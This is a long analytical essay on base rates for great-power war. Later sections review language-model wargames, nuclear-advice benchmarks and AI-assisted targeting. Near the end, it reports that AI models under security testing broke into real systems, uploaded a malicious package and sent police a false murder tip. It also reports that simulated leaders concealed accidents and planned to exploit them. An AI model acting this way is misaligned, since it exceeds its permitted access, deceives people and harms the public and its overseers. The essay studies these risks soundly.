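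If a crisis as serious as the one over Cuba has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a 1 to 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war by mistake, such crises add 0.02 to 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk. Lundgren estimates a 7 percent chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cuban crisis.

The total risk is 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year, or about 0.5 to 5 percent over ten years. The two ranges of 1 to 10 percent are judgements, and someone who trusts leaders less could reasonably double the upper limit. The earlier range of 6 to 18 percent for a great-power war already includes this risk.

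Most of this estimate is above the limit of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points suggested by conventional wars. Few of those wars gave a leader only minutes to decide whether an attack was real.

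## Combining the counts into one estimate and judging its limits

The 6 to 18 percent chance of a great-power war in the next ten years comes from counting past ones, so it doesn't show how the next one might start. Estimating each part of the rate separately and then combining them shows which part matters most and gives a second total to compare with the first.

### Three routes to a great-power war

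One great power can deliberately attack another. A local war between other states, or between a great power and a smaller state, can widen until great powers are fighting each other. An accident or false alarm can also start a war that no government planned. The yearly rate is the sum of the three routes:

yearly rate = D + (W × J × F) + (N × Q)

- D: deliberate attacks by one great power on another, per year
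- W: local wars per year
- J: the chance that a great power fights in a local war, as attacker or helper
- F: the chance that a rival great power then fights it
- N: serious accidents, false alarms and similar incidents per year
- Q: the chance that such an incident leads to a great-power war

Wars that leaders choose because of a false belief belong to the first two routes, since someone still decided to attack.

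Of the ten great-power wars since 1816, three began with a direct clash between great powers (the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars), and five began as local wars that widened (the Crimean War, the War of Italian Unification, both world wars and the Korean War). The other two, the Soviet-Japanese border wars, fit the incident route best, although local commanders chose to escalate them.

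### Low, middle and high cases

No great power has deliberately started a war by attacking another since 1945, so estimating D requires a prior. The Jeffreys prior adds half a war to the count. Applying it separately to each of the three routes would add one and a half wars and, with Korea left out, raise the overall estimate from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year just because we split the question into three. Sharing a single half between the routes avoids this and gives D a middle value of 0.2 percent a year.

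The Correlates of War list gives about 0.5 local wars a year, but crisis data suggest a higher rate. NSI (2024), an American research company, counts 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019, or 5.3 a year. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports that 17 percent of crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Multiplying these figures would give 0.9 wars a year. That is probably too high, because one war can contain several crises, but it works as an upper value.

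Great powers have fought in many local wars since 1945, from Hungary in 1956 to Ukraine today, so J is fairly large. F is much smaller. Suppose a rival has promised to defend the victim in one such war in ten, and fights in 30 percent of those cases. If it fights in 2 percent of the other cases, it fights in about 5 percent overall.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | No such war since 1945; low value assumed |
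| W | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | War list and crisis data; low value assumed |
| J | 30% | 40% | 50% | Assumed |
| F | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumed, guided by how often allies join |
| N | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 31 of the 60 incidents listed by Baum and colleagues |
| Q | 1 in 800 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 80 | Chosen to match the earlier risk of nuclear war by mistake |

N leaves out the 29 incidents of deliberate escalation, which belong to the other routes. Multiplying the inputs gives these yearly rates:

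| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Local war that widens | 0.24% | 1.00% | 4.50% |
| Accident or false alarm | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.50% |
| Total per year | 0.39% | 1.36% | 5.60% |
| Chance in ten years | 4% | 13% | 43% |
| Wars expected in 81 years | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The count of wars gave 0.6 to 2 percent a year. The middle total is inside that range, and the low total is slightly below it. The high total, 5.6 percent a year, is nearly three times the upper end. At that rate, there would have been only a 6 percent chance of no more than one great-power war since 1945.

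A forecaster can use the record to decide how much weight to give each case. Suppose the middle case starts with a weight of 50 percent and the low and high cases with 25 percent each, which makes the average ten-year risk 18 percent. If the Korean War counts as a great-power war, updating on the record lowers the high case's weight to 5 percent and the average risk to 12 percent. If it doesn't count, the high case's weight falls to 1 percent and the average risk to 8 percent.

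Giving even odds to a decline in the rate after 1945 produced the same two figures. The match is weak confirmation, because both methods use the same 81 years and someone who knows the earlier result can easily choose inputs that reproduce it. It therefore does not justify narrowing the earlier range of 6 to 18 percent.

The formula is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Local wars that widen account for about three-quarters of the middle total. Doubling F raises the ten-year risk from 13 to 21 percent, while doubling Q raises it only to 14 percent. A study of how AI changes the risk should therefore cover how governments decide to join wars as well as false alarms.

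### How small disagreements multiply

The high case is so high partly because W, J and F are all set near the top of their ranges. Each is at most about twice its middle value, but together they make the widening route 4.5 times as large.

Two forecasts from 2022 show the same effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated the chance that a nuclear attack would kill a resident of London in the next month. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear policy, made a rival estimate. Scoblic and Rosenberg compare the two estimates step by step. The last row shows the product of the steps.

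| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% |
| An informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| A person still in central London dies | 78% | 78% |
| All four | 24 in a million | 355 in a million |

The forecasters never differ by more than a factor of four on a single step, but their results differ by a factor of 15. Much of the gap comes from one disagreement that affects two steps. Samotsvety thought governments could probably control escalation after the first nuclear strike, which makes an attack on London less likely and leaves more time to escape. Scoblic doubted this and so gave higher risk figures for both steps. Someone who treated the two steps as separate judgements would underestimate how far wrong the final figure could be.

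Scoblic also broke the first step into two. He put the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year at 5 percent and the chance that it would turn nuclear at 25 percent, which gives 1.25 percent for the whole step, compared with Samotsvety's 0.8 percent. Splitting the step helps because history is some guide to how often nuclear powers clash conventionally, though not to how often such clashes turn nuclear. Scoblic based the 25 percent on his own judgement and an informal survey of experts, whose answers varied widely.

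### Where the routes overlap

Some wars could begin as an incident and widen through an alliance. For example, a Chinese and a Philippine ship could collide, and the clash could grow into a war that the United States joins. A forecaster who included such wars in both W × J × F and N × Q would count them twice.

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to assign each possible war to the route by which it began. This makes little difference in the middle case. If half of the accident route consists of wars already counted as widening, the total falls from 1.36 to 1.28 percent a year, and the ten-year risk from 13 to 12 percent. The overlap matters much more when calculating each route's share of past wars, because a war like the First World War could count under all three routes.

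Multiplying averages can cause a larger error. In a hypothetical example, half of local wars occur in regions where rivals compete. A great power fights in 60 percent of these wars, and a rival then fights that power in 9 percent of those cases. For the other half of local wars, the figures are 20 percent and 1 percent. The simple averages are 40 percent and 5 percent, and their product is 2 percent. But multiplying within each group first gives 5.4 percent and 0.2 percent, so the true chance that a local war becomes a great-power war is their average, 2.8 percent.

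Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the wars that draw in one great power also tend to draw in its rival. F should therefore be calculated only from wars that a great power has entered, which makes it 7 percent in this example. Using 7 percent instead of 5 in the middle case would raise the estimate for the widening route from 1.0 to 1.4 percent a year.

### The reference class problem

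Any single case belongs to many reference classes, and the base rate can differ greatly between them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, under which the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event is more common in one than in the other.

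One of their examples is a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a former boy scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent judging by all spectators, 10 percent judging by the scouts, and 33 percent judging by the Canadians. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class with reliable data, but Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the narrowest class has no other members.

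International crises present the same difficulty. Rao's figures show how often crises since 1945 escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war:

| Reference class | Share that escalated |
|---|---|
| All crises | About 42% |
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a non-violent military move | 19% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | 69% |
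| Lower stakes | 37% |

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan that began without shooting would be a non-violent military move, but leaders in Taipei would probably see it as a threat to Taiwan's existence. The base rate could therefore be 19 or 69 percent, depending on which reference class we use, and neither class is a good guide to crises between nuclear powers. Rao is right that a rate for all pairs of countries would be worse, because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about, but that doesn't show which class is best.

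Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 100 crises a 20 percent chance of escalating, and another gives each a 60 percent chance. If 22 escalate, the second model was clearly wrong about that group, and its makers can correct it. Any large disagreement between two models creates a test of this kind. A forecast of great-power war over one decade can't be tested this way because there will be only one outcome. Whether or not war occurs, the result would be compatible with both a 6 percent and an 18 percent chance.

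### Selection effects in crises

States choose which crises to enter, and their reasons also affect how the crises end. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) uses this to explain a dispute over how often threats prevent an attack on another state. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another, and judged that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the data, accepted only ten cases as real tests of deterrence, and counted at most two of those as successes.

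The two teams agreed on the definition of deterrence and blamed their different results on how they coded the cases. Fearon thinks the deeper reason is that Lebow and Stein removed cases in which the threats were not very credible. Removing them leaves the cases in which threats are most likely to fail, even though it sounds like a sensible way to test deterrence.

An invented example shows why. Two defenders each face 100 possible challengers, 80 of them mildly motivated and 20 strongly motivated. The first defender is clearly willing to fight, so only the 20 strongly motivated challengers provoke a crisis, and 12 of them attack despite its threats. The second looks weak, so all 100 provoke a crisis. When it unexpectedly threatens to fight, most back down, but 26 attack. The first defender's threats fail 60 percent of the time and the second's only 26 percent, yet the first suffers fewer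 than half as many attacks.

A higher rate of escalation per crisis can therefore mean that deterrence is working, so a forecaster using the three-route formula shouldn't change one input and hold the others fixed. If the United States made its promise to Japan more credible, there would probably be fewer crises over Japan, but the remaining ones would involve more determined challengers. The 17 percent of crises that became full-scale wars is a fair guide to the future only if governments keep choosing their crises in much the same way.

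### Wars that would leave nobody to count them

A different selection effect arises because only survivors can study history. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have killed all observers. Anyone alive to check would find no such catastrophe in the past, however high the risk was. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the claim that this biases estimates based on the historical record.

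Suppose that half of a large number of worlds have a 1 percent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and the other half have a 0.1 percent risk. After 81 years, 44 percent of the riskier worlds and 92 percent of the safer ones still have people in them. Survivors in both kinds of world find a clean record, but 68 percent of the surviving worlds are the safer kind. This gives a survivor some reason to lean towards the lower risk, if people should treat their own survival as evidence.

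If our survival counts as evidence about the risk of war, ordinary statistical methods need no correction. Even if it doesn't, the record would understate the risk only of wars that would leave nobody to record them, which are a small part of the ten-year question. A great-power war that killed a few thousand people, or even tens of millions, would still be in the historical record. This bias could affect the estimate for the accident route most, because that route consists mainly of nuclear wars. Doubling that estimate would raise the middle estimate from 13 to 14 percent.

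### Can anyone predict a single war?

Gartzke argues that even a perfect theory of war could not predict individual wars. In his model in *War Is in the Error Term*, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it. War costs the first state $20, and only the second state knows its own cost. Suppose the second state's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50.

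If the first state demands $75, the second gets $25 by agreeing. If the second fights, it expects $50 minus its cost, so it fights when its cost is below $25, which is true half the time. The first state can't tell whether the cost is that low. If it could, it would change its demand and avoid the war. The governments' offers already reflect the information they have, so the remaining cause of war is what neither they nor outside observers could have known.

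Gartzke concludes that the best predictions of which crises will become wars will be right about as often as chance. But the one-half chance of war in the model depends on how much the first state demands. That state would do better to demand $65, which gives it $54.50 on average instead of $52.50. The second state would then fight only if its cost was below $15, so the chance of war would be 30 percent. The probability of war can therefore be stable and well below half even when it is impossible to predict whether a particular crisis will lead to war.

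Real crises also look somewhat more predictable than the crises Gartzke describes. Those that began with violence escalated about three times as often as those that began with non-violent military moves. The comparison is a little unfair, since a crisis that starts with violence has already escalated, but knowing how a crisis began still allows better predictions than guessing. These predictions would often be wrong, however, as 39 percent of the crises that began violently never reached serious clashes.

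Gartzke's argument is a much smaller problem for base rates than for predictions about a particular crisis. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Gartzke also thinks theories can identify pairs of states that are very unlikely to fight, and this helps in deciding which cases belong in a reference class.

### Do base rates beat forecasting models?

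Researchers have tried for decades to predict wars from data on states and their relations. Williford and Atkinson (2018) report in *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict* that most earlier attempts had low success rates, though their own model did substantially better.

The best recent tests come from VIEWS, a conflict-forecasting project run from Oslo and Uppsala. In its first competition, researchers predicted changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a forecast of no change beat most models on common measures. Even the most sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

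For the second competition, 13 teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began, so they couldn't fit their models to the results. The organisers compared the forecasts with simple benchmarks, including "conflictology", which treats each monthly death count from a place's past year as an equally likely outcome for any coming month. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, reported that as of February 2025 this benchmark led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas.

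Models did somewhat better when teams tested them on earlier years. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one competing model, which combines many decision trees to predict monthly deaths in squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. The scores below measure how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened, so lower scores are better.

| Year | Main model | Best simple benchmark | Model's advantage |
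|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |

Every forecast did far worse in 2021, a year of very heavy fighting in Ethiopia. The model's advantage almost disappeared that year, and predicting no deaths anywhere would have scored only 1.6 percent worse than the model. The model was also better at predicting where people would die than when they would die.

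Other results are more favourable to complex models. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) finds that a neural network called HydraNet and an earlier VIEWS model both clearly beat a no-change forecast on most measures. But the no-change forecast stayed competitive on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. How well complex models compare therefore depends on the measure and the benchmark, and a no-change forecast is easier to beat than one that uses a year of data.

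Much of the models' predictive power comes from past conflict, which is itself a kind of base rate. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) predicts conflict from just four measures of past fighting nearby. It also reports that when VIEWS added social and geographic data to a model based mainly on conflict history, one accuracy score rose from 0.892 to 0.923 and another rose only from 0.225 to 0.227.

These tests support starting from historical averages, but they provide less evidence about great-power war because they mostly concern ongoing conflicts, where last year's deaths are a good guide to this year's. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) point out in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* that predicting the start of a conflict is a separate and harder problem, partly because new conflicts are rare. A forecast based on the past year would have put the risk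 of a new great-power war at zero every year since the Korean War. It would have been right each year, but the same method would fail to predict the next such war.

Standard scores can't settle whether to forecast the long-run rate or zero for events this rare. Over 81 years with one great-power war, a forecaster who gave a 1.36 percent chance every year would have a Brier score only about 1 percent better than one who always gave zero. The main reason to use the long-run rate is that it is dangerous to plan as if the risk were zero.

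### What the rates can support

Historical rates are good enough for a few purposes:

- **Orders of magnitude.** A yearly risk of around 1 percent fits the record. At 10 percent, the chance of one great-power war or none since 1945 would be less than 1 in 300.
- **A rough ranking of routes.** Widening local wars come first in all three cases. The other two routes have overlapping ranges, so their order is uncertain.
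- **A starting point.** A forecaster can begin at about 12 percent for ten years and move as evidence arrives.

They are not good enough for others:

- **Dates.** A constant rate gives 2027 and 2036 the same risk.
- **Single crises.** The base rate for a crisis over Taiwan could be 19 or 69 percent, depending on the class.
- **Small differences.** Telling a yearly risk of 1.2 percent from one of 1.4 percent would take about 13,000 years of records.

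## What AI systems do in simulated crises and in use

The starting figure of 12 percent for the next ten years comes from a period in which people made nearly all the decisions in a crisis. AI could change the risk by shaping the advice leaders receive or how armed forces choose targets. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A model is therefore more likely to affect a nuclear crisis through the advice it gives leaders than by making the decision to use the weapons.

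### The first wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which a single language model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models and three starting scenarios: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

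All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. About 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the version with no initial conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to consider ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Nuclear attacks fell from about six per ten runs to none.

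Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. A test of one small model can't support that broad a conclusion, and a government in a real crisis might ask for a plan to win instead. But their result shows that a model has no fixed rate of escalation that a forecaster could apply to real crises.

Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In a wargame, 107 national security experts in 21 teams advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams playing the same game. In the first move, an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models were more willing to escalate than the experts. GPT-3.5 was more willing to let the weapon fire automatically,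 and GPT-4 was more willing to let it do the targeting.

Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models showed no clear tendency to be more aggressive than the experts after this accident, which is the kind people fear could start a war. A later version of *Human vs. Machine*, with 214 experts, reports the same main findings.

Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices, which makes the models poor stand-ins for any particular leader. Lamparth and colleagues also note that when the American military tried replacing human wargame players with older kinds of computer model, nuclear use rose. Escalation in wargames may therefore be due as much to removing people as to using language models.

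### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed simulation so far. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

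Every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, were used in 95 percent of the games. The true share may be lower because Payne counts every game in which a side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, and two of the higher levels are only threats to destroy cities. The tournament had only three all-out nuclear attacks. Claude threatened cities in 64 percent of its games but never launched an all-out attack.

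Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring discouraged concessions. A side that conceded usually lost territory, and the rules gave neither side credit for a peaceful settlement. Real leaders can lose a disputed island and still count the crisis as a success because they avoided a war.

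### Alliances and deadlines in the games

One scenario tested the fear of losing allies, and the resulting crises differed greatly depending on the model. Each leader read that allied governments were watching and would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. When Claude played against Gemini, the crisis escalated to threats against cities. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

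But the allies existed only in the briefing and could not join the fighting, so the game can't show whether AI advice would make a great power more likely to enter an ally's war. This is a serious gap because local wars that widen account for about three-quarters of the middle estimate of the risk.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, did give allies their own roles. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. But the dispute was within an alliance, so this study doesn't fill the gap either.

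In Payne's games, deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but typically escalated to threats against cities when there was a deadline.

The deadline games also had more alarming stories, so time pressure alone may not explain why the AI seemed more dangerous in them. In one game, the leaders were told that the rival might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

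A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure of a false alarm. A leader with ten minutes to check a warning has too little time to think. In the games, a deadline only set when play would end, and the models went through the same reasoning steps each turn with or without one. The deadline gave the losing side a reason to gamble before the final turn, which is closer to the motive for a preventive war.

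The scenario about an imminent attack tested how models treat a doubtful warning. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. Claude began another game by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Stanislav Petrov had similar doubts about the Soviet satellite warning in 1983. Whether an AI adviser would make a false alarm more dangerous may therefore depend on which model a government uses.

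### What happened after the accidents

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a side chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with announcements and other signals, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns.

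The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none ever told it. Some planned to take advantage of the accident instead. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably led its rival to overestimate Gemini's willingness to take risks, and planned to use this impression to secure its gains. The rivals treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

Two of the three all-out attacks were accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed territory, and in another it chose a final warning. The simulation turned both choices into attacks on cities.

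Gemini, the opponent in both games, had badly underestimated GPT-5.2 even before the accidents. It had predicted an all-out conventional attack in the first game and had predicted a nuclear threat five steps below the final warning in the second.

These results bear on how likely an accident is to lead to war. That chance would rise if AI advisers encouraged governments to hide their own accidents and to treat a rival's accidents as attacks. The results can't show how often real accidents will happen, because Payne set the rate.

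The games cannot show whether people would have been more open than the models, because no people played. They also did not test whether a rival would have believed an honest message about the accident, since no model sent one. Such a message might have failed, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim an accident.

In real incidents, governments have sometimes given notice that never reached the people who needed it, as with Norway's rocket launch in 1995. AI could help in such cases by matching a radar track with a launch notice in seconds. The accidents in Payne's simulations couldn't show this benefit because there was no notice to find.

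### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single recommendations instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

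The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of these answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of those choices were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The length of Payne's games partly explains the gap between that and the widespread nuclear use in them, because even a small chance per decision accumulates over a game. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The scoring and the rivals' provocations probably explain much of the remaining gap.

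All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. That is compatible with fairly consistent answers, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only 44 percent of the time. More worryingly, on 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the same question could produce such different advice.

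The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This isn't necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear policies. In a sample the team examined closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

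The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether replacing a human adviser with a model would make nuclear threats more common. It also leaves out options that real governments often use, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time.

The benchmark is more useful as a warning about nuclear threats than about nuclear attacks. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools could make nuclear threats seem normal by suggesting them so readily. More threats would give rivals more chances to misread one another, even if no human or machine adviser recommended a strike.

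### One model, very different results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt can change some models' answers. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a game in which only that country had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the rival could not retaliate.

When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. The other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini Pro 3.1 when its side was winning. The remaining five models launched in most runs in every language.

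Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with human suffering. That is plausible, since the answers in Japanese mentioned moral costs more often, but nobody outside the companies can check the models' training data.

A further test shows how sensitive all these numbers are to the wording of the prompt. Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Without any such instruction, it had launched in only 40 percent of runs in English. Telling the model to reason in the language it was already using therefore raised the launch rate by 53 percentage points, almost as much as the 56-point difference between the English and Japanese instructions.

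Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results differ enormously:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single recommendation in a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | A game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | A final move with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

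The rows measure different things, and Payne's figures may include some threats, but the contrast is too large for these differences to explain most of it. The design of the test clearly matters more than any general tendency of the model. A forecaster shouldn't treat any of these percentages as the chance that AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

Comparisons within one study are more useful because they show what makes escalation more or less likely. If a short instruction or a change of language can alter a model's advice, governments could make models safer by testing their prompts carefully, but they could also make the models more dangerous without noticing.

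### How people respond to advice from AI

Alarming advice from an AI system affects the risk of war only if someone acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is good reason to doubt it. In the 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system.

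In one study, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave officers too trusting of it, while thorough training might help. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the study can't show how often an officer would relay a false warning.

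In their wargame, Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the new weapon was accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well the crew was trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the experts' recommendations. The experts may have paid too little attention to the weapon's reliability, but with only 21 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

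More trust in machines would not always make false alarms worse. American officers were right to trust their radar and satellites during the false alarm of 1979, although Petrov was right to doubt his satellites in 1983. The danger comes from trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies, especially if several sensors feed into the same AI program. An error in that program could then make a false alarm look as though independent sources had confirmed it.

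### Threats backed by automation

A government might also deliberately give an automatic system some control, to make a threat more believable. A rival may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over a small ally, but the system would leave the leader no choice.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz's 2025 study *Out of the Loop Again* used survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, based on a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. According to Payne's summary, automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

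If so, automation could strengthen deterrence while making an accidental war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious crisis occurs once every 20 years and has a 10 percent chance of becoming a war. If an automated threat halved that chance, the yearly risk of war would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The threat would be believed only if the system stayed on between crises. A yearly chance of a mistaken launch above 0.25 percent would outweigh the benefit, even before counting how much worse a nuclear war would be.

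The experiments can show how people react to a described threat, but not that a government would build such a system or that a rival would believe the government had given up control.

### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Evidence from the field avoids some of the problems of simulations, but there is much less of it. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled American targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

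The cause is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

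Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's June 2026 article on the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

These explanations can overlap. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst might have made the same mistake, but a faster process could have left less time to catch it. Without the Pentagon's findings, the strike can't show how much AI raises the rate of targeting errors.

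Speed can increase the number of errors even if AI makes each decision more accurate. If human staff chose 100 targets a day and got one in 100 wrong, they would make one error a day. A system that chose 1,000 targets a day and got one in 200 wrong would make five.

The strike did not start a crisis between states, because the countries involved were already at war. No great power entered the war on Iran's side. Similar errors would be more dangerous if they killed a rival great power's soldiers or diplomats. The American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was such a mistake, and it did not lead to war. A military that strikes ten times as many targets would have many more chances to make such mistakes.

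### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

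Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by AI models on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune and The Business Times, it took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

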